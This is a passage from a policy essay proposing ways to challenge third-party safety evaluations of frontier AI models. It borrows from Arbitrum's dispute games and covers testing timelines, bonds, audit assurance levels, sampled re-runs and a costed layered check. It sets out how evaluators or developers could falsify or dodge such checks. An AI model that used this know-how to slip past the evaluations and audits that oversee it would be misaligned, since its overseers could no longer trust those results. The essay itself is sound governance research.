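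Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* accepts the $100 million figure but says that honest parties would get their bonds back and the attacker would lose everything. Arbitrum also relies on pools, in which many people contribute to one bond. A contributor can run the software to confirm that the claim is true before paying in. Arbitrum still kept an approved list of participants on Nova, its smaller blockchain. A bond large enough to deter delay would be a big share of the $46 million there, so few people would have a reason to post one.

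Winners receive only 1% of the confiscated bonds. A larger reward would help an attacker who also posts the honest side's bond through a friend and collects the winnings. If the winner took half, as in the original Arbitrum design, this attacker would get half of the confiscated money back. Rewards large enough to motivate checking can therefore make it cheaper for attackers to cause delay.

### The AI calendar

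Outside evaluators of AI models often get about as much time for the whole test as Arbitrum allows for a challenge. Most of the examples below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, where the blogger miclchen collected published access times with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The list quotes developers' system cards and evaluators' reports. The last row is the METR evaluation described earlier.

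| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | 7 days or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

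Many developers publish no figure, so the figures in the table may not be typical. Brundage and colleagues also found that access before a launch rarely began more than a few weeks ahead.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or re-run failed tests. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. A challenger who started after the evaluator would have even less time.

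The model may also change during the test. METR published a diary of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was final. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally run its tests again. METR had about two days to collect most of the results in the draft it sent OpenAI on November 14. The public report appeared on November 19.

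There is little time between an evaluation's findings and the model's release. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 with OpenAI on August 1, 2025, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. Outsiders often have no time to challenge the findings before release, because METR's summary for a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 first appears in the system card published with the model.

New models follow quickly too. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 4, 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That was ten weeks after METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer may keep an older model running after releasing its successor, but evaluators often test early checkpoints that developers never release.

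### Day 15 and day 60

Suppose the evaluator in the running example has ten working days to run its 512 tasks and then posts its score of 217. Challengers get 20 working days to object, since repeating the test takes about as long as the original run. The developer releases the model one week after the report and a successor ten weeks after the report. One challenger objects on the last day, and each side takes one working day to reply in every round.

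| Working day | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | Evaluator posts the report |
| 15 | Developer releases the model |
| 30 | Window closes, with one objection |
| 48 | Nine-round dispute over the tally would end |
| 60 | Developer replaces the model |
| 96 | 33-round dispute over the model's output would end |

If the referee finds on day 48 that the reported score was too low, the model has already been public for 33 working days. The developer can withdraw a model on its own servers, but it can't undo an attack already carried out with the model's help. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model at all. A rollup avoids this problem by holding the money until the window closes, so a false claim that a challenger catches does no harm.

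In the dispute over the model's output, the referee may need the developer to repeat part of a run on day 96, after the successor has arrived. If the developer has deleted the old model, the developer should bear the loss whether the report was alarming or flattering, because only the developer could have kept the model. If the referee ruled against the evaluator instead, a developer could overturn an alarming report by deleting the model, and if the referee ruled against the challenger, the developer could protect a flattering report the same way. A dispute over the tally can continue without the model, since it needs only the committed marks.

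### Holding back the release

A regulator could require the developer to wait until the challenge window closes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators eventually authorise high-risk models on the basis of independent tests, and demand more tests or safeguards if the results are unsatisfactory. In the example, waiting until day 30 would delay the developer by three weeks, a large share of the ten weeks before the successor arrives.

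The European code is more lenient on timing. If the regulator considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send its full report on a model's risks up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The model could be public for three weeks before the regulator receives the full report.

A strict wait would also give rivals a reason to obstruct. A competitor could object on day 30 and hold up the release until day 48, or day 96 if it chose a longer dispute. A staged release would reduce that incentive. The developer could first release the model to a small group of customers, or with the disputed ability blocked, and open it to everyone after the deadline.

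Starting the checks earlier would burden the developer less. The evaluator could post results in batches, so challengers could read the first transcripts while later tasks were still running. Evaluators who work inside the company could start weeks before the final checkpoint exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some serious incidents arise long before that checkpoint. Early results may not apply to the released model, though, so the evaluator would still have to repeat some tests at the end.

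### Keeping the old model

Charnock and colleagues recommend that outsiders keep access to a tested model after its successor arrives, so that they can repeat the evaluation. Storage is a small part of the cost, because a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one disk. Keeping compatible hardware and software ready to run it is more expensive, but the developer would need only enough capacity for disputes, not for millions of customers.

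Under the European code, developers should keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years. The code doesn't list a working copy of the model, and a run can't be repeated from a description alone. A regulator could add the weights and serving software to the list. The duty to keep these could end when the challenge window and any open disputes have closed.

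### A clock for each side

A chess clock that gave each side ten working days in total would limit the whole dispute to 20 working days, however many rounds it took. Each side would have about a day per move in a nine-round dispute. In a 33-round dispute, each would have about two and a half working hours per move, which is enough time for a program to respond but probably not for a legal department.

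Deadlines also have to allow for cases where someone can't communicate freely. An evaluator or challenger can usually reach the regulator, but a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from saying anything useful. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before it was published, as it later did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions.

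Keeping a message off Ethereum costs the attacker money for every block, while a contractual veto costs the developer nothing and may have no time limit. A longer challenge window can't solve that. The rules should let challengers go to the referee without the developer's permission, and should count any time the developer spends reviewing material or restoring access against the developer's own time limit.

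The referee could set a single deadline for all objections and rule on them together, as BoLD does. Otherwise, a party could contest the 512 transcripts one at a time. False identities would be less of a threat than on a blockchain, because the regulator would know who the approved challengers were. A developer could still pay several friendly organisations to object to an alarming report, so the report should remain in force until the disputes end.

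### Making the loser pay

If each objection delayed a release, a bond based on Arbitrum's reasoning would have to cover the developer's losses. Suppose a week's delay costs the developer $20 million. A government could back a bond of that size, but few nonprofits that depend on donations, as METR does, could. The developer could easily afford to contest a report it disliked.

Pooling money for the bond wouldn't help much, because potential contributors can't read the secret transcripts to judge whether the objection is sound. In BoLD, an honest challenger always gets its bond back, but an honest challenger to an AI evaluation could lose its bond, because reviewers may disagree about what counts as cheating in a transcript. With a $1 million bond and a 10% chance of losing despite a reasonable objection, a challenger would lose $100,000 on average, plus the cost of the check.

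A regulator could instead waive the bond for approved challengers and limit how many objections each may file. It could require them to identify a specific entry or broken rule at the start, which would also rule out open-ended complaints about elicitation. A challenger that repeatedly made baseless objections would lose its approval. The regulator could order a party that acted in bad faith to pay the other side's costs, but not one that was merely wrong. A staged release would reduce the harm from delay, and so the need for large bonds.

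### Reports with an end date

Even a report that survives every challenge describes only one version of a model in one harness, so each report should state when it expires. METR did something similar in its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, judging the risk from OpenAI's further development to be low over the following six months, provided there was no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power.

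The European code has similar rules for developers' own reports. A developer should update its report if the model's abilities, tools or use change materially, or if new findings undermine the old tests. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it should finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it should also send an update at least every six months unless, for example, nothing has changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

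An outside evaluation could expire under similar conditions. The fingerprints of the weights and harness would make some changes easy to detect, but a regulator would have to decide which ones mattered. A full new test after every bug fix would be wasteful, but if small changes never required one, an old report could end up attached to a very different model.

Expiry could also let developers and evaluators escape disputes. A developer could make a minor update so that a report with an alarming finding expires, or an evaluator could wait for a false report to expire and then reclaim its bond. The finding should carry over as a warning on the new version until someone has tested that version, and the referee should keep the bond until it has settled every objection to the old report.

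## Where a dispute procedure would fit in the present system of AI auditing

A regulator could build a dispute procedure on existing practices and proposals. Developers already correct evaluators' drafts, outsiders sometimes repeat developers' tests, and researchers have proposed a body to inspect evaluators. But these arrangements give an outsider almost no way to dispute a published result.

### Who can object today

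The developer usually has the best chance to object, because it sees a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues would still let the developer correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor had missed and respond to preliminary conclusions, but only at set points in the audit. The auditor would record these objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitrator could decide while the rest of the audit continued.

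This resembles a challenge, since one side alleges an error and a third party can rule on it. But only the developer can bring one, so errors that make the developer look good may go uncorrected.

The Frontier Model Forum describes another practice, the confirmatory assessment, in which an outsider checks the developer's own tests. It can take three forms:

- **Replication.** The assessor repeats some tests, usually those with results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This often exposes coding errors or biased scoring.
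- **Methodology review.** The assessor asks whether a test measures the right thing, such as real hacking ability and not just puzzle-solving. This can't reveal errors that appear only when the test runs.
- **Holistic review.** The assessor follows the argument from the results to the conclusion about safety.

These checks cover much the same issues as disputes over transcripts, grading and conclusions, but here the developer is the asserter and also chooses its challenger. A regulator could commission the same checks on an outside evaluator's report.

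Brundage and colleagues come closest to that with their proposal for an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. A similar nonprofit for AI would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious violations. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would be a real challenge to the first auditor's work, although the oversight body would presumably choose which audits to repeat.

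### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditors do | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks and largely trust the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, or abilities that need sophisticated elicitation |
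| AAL-2 | Spend months on the audit, interview staff and repeat a sample of the company's tests | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, or compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to evade checks |

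In January 2026, only AAL-1 was practical. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027.

A dispute procedure could be useful at any level, because it guards against mistakes or deception by the auditor, while the levels mainly describe how well an audit guards against those by the company. It would fit most naturally at AAL-3, which uses several auditors and relies on at least one being honest and competent. Refereed delegation relies on the same assumption about its workers. If the auditors at AAL-3 disagreed about a computation, a referee could use the search described earlier to find out who was right.

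### Repeating 2% of submissions

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a more concrete set of checks. Each evaluator submits its results with an evidence package that includes the original scores, settings and random seeds. An independent reviewer checks the submission against a checklist before it joins the shared pool of results. Another evaluator then re-runs 2% of submissions.

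The sample of submissions to re-run must include every submitting organisation at least once per cycle. Priority for the remaining re-runs goes to submissions close to a safety cut-off, such as the 20% share of unsafe actions at which an agent gets the lowest safety rating. If a re-run's result falls outside the reported confidence interval, the re-runner flags it. When the author, reviewer and re-runner can't agree, a governance body decides from the recorded evidence and logs the outcome.

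Unlike optimistic verification, this doesn't depend on a volunteer coming forward, but it gives outsiders no way to start a dispute. The 2% rate is also low. With ten organisations, a cycle would need 500 submissions for the sample to include each organisation once. By the earlier formula for random inspections, a 2% chance of a check would deter an evaluator that could gain $2 million only if the penalty exceeded $98 million. The safeguards include no fine, although an evaluator may also fear for its reputation.

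The confidence interval is also a loose test for a repeated run. In the running example, the interval is about 38% to 47%. If the evaluator had reported 217 passes when the true count was 237, the re-run would score 46.3%, which is inside the interval, and nobody would flag the discrepancy. Since the re-runner has the seeds, it should compare the results task by task wherever the hardware allows exact repetition. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that re-running a sample can't eliminate the conflict of interest in self-evaluation, and they haven't yet tested the framework across real deployments.

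### PeerBench and the cost of disagreeing

PeerBench is closer to an open challenge. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, present it as a prototype platform where members write secret tests for AI models and review one another's work:

1. A contributor writes a test and a program to score it, then commits to both with a hash.
2. The contributor runs the registered models on the test and records their answers.
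3. At least three randomly chosen reviewers see small random portions of the test. They compare these with the commitment, re-run the scoring and rate the test's quality from −1 to 2.
4. When the test retires, the platform publishes the questions, answers, logs and reviews. Any member can then report an error, and the central server decides what to do.

Contributors and reviewers also put up collateral, which they can lose for misconduct. Reviewers can lose it for systematically disagreeing with the consensus, and their reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the final ones. This creates the same problem as UMA's token votes, since a reviewer who reports a fault that everyone else has missed may lose collateral or reputation. Reviewers can see one another's ratings of the same test, so a lazy reviewer can copy them. Hiding the ratings until everyone has submitted would prevent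 this copying, but reviewers would still be under pressure to agree.

Reputation also affects how much a test counts towards a model's score. The weight is

0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100),

with a minimum of zero. If reviewers give a test a quality of 0, it still gets a weight of 0.6 if its author has a reputation of 200. A newcomer with no reputation would need a quality of about 0.86 for the same weight.

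The main problem for a safety evaluation is that members can inspect a full test only after it is retired, which may be long after a developer has used the score to justify a release. Evaluators also can't publish hazardous hacking tasks, even after retiring them. The early check by reviewers would suit safety evaluations better, with cleared reviewers replacing ordinary members. Wohnig and colleagues call for more analysis of whether participants could game the incentives.

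### What the law and the White House accord require

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, and as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord had no deadlines until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

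| What each company has promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards for those safeguards | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

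The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The January standards cover the companies' safety controls but not how auditors test or report.

Professional auditors have noticed the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor calls for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules could bring it business, but the question is still a good one.

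President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems, so rivals do sometimes grant access. But neither company was disputing an outside evaluator's report.

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the US federal government doesn't regulate the development of the most advanced models, but California and New York do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protect whistleblowers and require developers to report incidents and produce transparency reports with risk assessments.

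The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for general-purpose models. Raza and colleagues explain that developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which are those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and any others that the European Commission designates. Developers must evaluate these models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The voluntary European code recommends time for testing, but this does not give anyone a right to contest the result.

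None of these duties gives an outsider the right to dispute an evaluator's report or repeat the tests behind it, though the detailed legal texts could contain narrower rights. Whistleblower protection comes closest, because it might help an employee who knows a report is false, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a ruling on the report.

Brundage and colleagues also point out that existing rules contain few substantive safety standards. Companies generally have to adopt a safety policy, but the law may not specify what the policy must achieve. A challenger could therefore argue that an evaluator had misreported a score, but would often have no legal limit to compare the score with.

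Governments could introduce a right to challenge through their purchasing rules, without a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. A purchasing agency could also require that approved challengers be able to dispute any report it accepts.

### Four layers for the 512 tasks

The procedure below combines the parts that seem most practical for the invented report of 217 passes. It is an inference, not an existing scheme, and its costs are rough estimates. They assume 100 million tokens per attempt, a leading model at ten times the per-token price given earlier for the small Llama model, and $150 an hour for staff and reviewers. One attempt then costs $1,200.

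| Layer | Who challenges | Evidence opened | Who decides | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | The referee's own program | All marks, fingerprints and the run log | The program | $5,000 |
| Replay of sampled tasks | A government institute | 59 transcripts, the saved test machines and the model | The referee | $100,000 |
| Grading panel | The developer, the institute or a second evaluator | Up to 60 transcripts | Five cleared reviewers | $90,000 |
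| Open call for counterexamples | Any registered tester | The exact claim, the harness and a sample target | The referee, with the panel's help if needed | $80,000, plus a $100,000 prize if someone succeeds |

A program can add up the 512 marks, apply the averaging rule the evaluator registered, and look for a transcript or an explanation for every run in the log. The referee should run these checks on every report before the challenge window opens, so that challengers don't spend time on mistakes a program could find.

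The referee picks 59 tasks at random after the evaluator has committed to the transcripts, and the institute replays them on the developer's premises. If 30 transcripts were invented, the sample would very probably include at least one of them, by the earlier spot-check formula. The computing would cost about $71,000, and the rest of the money would pay for about 200 hours of staff time. For short command-line tasks like those priced earlier, the computing would cost less than $150.

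If a replay doesn't match the transcript, the evaluator and the institute search for the first turn that differs, and the developer is responsible for the model's output. If the developer can't repeat its own arithmetic exactly, the referee can't treat every difference as an error, but the institute can still test statistically whether the transcripts came from the named model.

A grading panel would review up to 30 marks that approved challengers consider wrong, plus 30 transcripts that the referee picks at random. The random transcripts matter because a developer will mostly contest the marks that make its model look dangerous. If each of the five reviewers spends two hours per transcript, the panel would need up to 600 hours. This estimate assumes good search tools, since nobody can read 100 million tokens in two hours.

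A mark changes if at least four reviewers agree. If the panel changed 12 fails to passes and split on another eight, the report would give the score as 44.7% to 46.3%, depending on how readers count the eight. If many of the marks in the random sample were wrong, the referee would need to have the remaining 452 transcripts re-marked. That would cost about $136,000 more, even with only one reviewer per transcript.

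In an open call, the referee publishes the claim that the model can't break into a certain kind of network, along with the harness, the token budget and a sealed sample network that is not among the secret tasks. Testers send any successful attack privately to the referee, who restores the network and reruns the commands. The call stays open until the report expires.

The $80,000 would cover 50 free attempts and $20,000 in running costs. Without free attempts, a tester with a 1% chance of winning the $100,000 prize would expect to earn $1,000 from an attempt that costs $1,200. The referee should also record failed attempts, so readers can see how many people tried.

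Testers would also need legal protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which protect testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Developers could promise much of this protection without waiting for legislation. An open call for challengers would still be too dangerous for some claims, such as those about biological weapons, and the referee should let only cleared testers challenge them.

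### Paying for a second evaluation instead

The four layers together would cost about $275,000, slightly less than the cheapest AAL-1 audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimate. A regulator could instead spend the money on a second independent evaluation. The second evaluator couldn't afford to repeat all 512 tasks, because the computing alone would cost about $614,000, but it could spend $150,000 on computing and make 125 attempts with its own tasks and harness.

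| Fault in the first report | Layered procedure | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The marks add up to 207, not 217 | Finds it automatically | Probably misses it |
| The evaluator invented 30 failed runs | Very likely finds at least one | Probably can't distinguish it from chance |
| The grader rejected many good answers | Probably finds it | Finds it only with a better grader |
| The harness was weak or the budget too small | Finds it only if the open call succeeds | Has a good chance of finding it |
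| The tasks left out an important kind of attack | Probably misses it | May find it |

With 125 attempts, chance alone could move the second score by almost 9 percentage points in either direction, while thirty invented failures would change the first by only 6. Even a larger gap between the scores would be hard to interpret, because the evaluators used different tasks.

The second evaluation is much better at testing the conclusion. Suppose the first evaluator's harness was so weak that an important attack never worked, but the attack would succeed 5% of the time with a better harness. If the second evaluator used the better harness and spent all 125 attempts on that attack, it would almost certainly see at least one success. The first three layers would only confirm that the first evaluator had accurately reported its failed attempts.

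Whether a regulator should use a dispute procedure or buy a second evaluation depends on whether it is more worried about dishonest reporting or weak testing. If it trusts the evaluator, it should usually buy the second evaluation. It should also choose the second evaluator itself and insist on a different harness, or the second evaluation could have the same weaknesses as the first.

A regulator that oversees many reports can combine the layered checks with second evaluations. Using all four layers on five reports would cost $1.375 million. For slightly less, the regulator could run the automatic checks on all five, use the replay and grading panel on one chosen at random, and pay for three second evaluations at $300,000 each and three open calls. Checking one report in five would deter an evaluator with $2 million to gain only if it expected to lose more than $8 million if caught. Few evaluators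 could pay that, but the threat of losing their accreditation might deter them as much if an oversight body could revoke it.

The companies in the White House accord could prepare for such checks in the contracts they sign with auditors in December. The contracts could require fingerprints of the tasks and harness, an outside log of every run, and a deposit of the evidence with a custodian. They could also let the auditor speak to a referee without the company's permission. These terms would cost little compared with the audit, but the companies need to agree to them before testing starts, because nobody can produce a trustworthy log of the runs afterwards.
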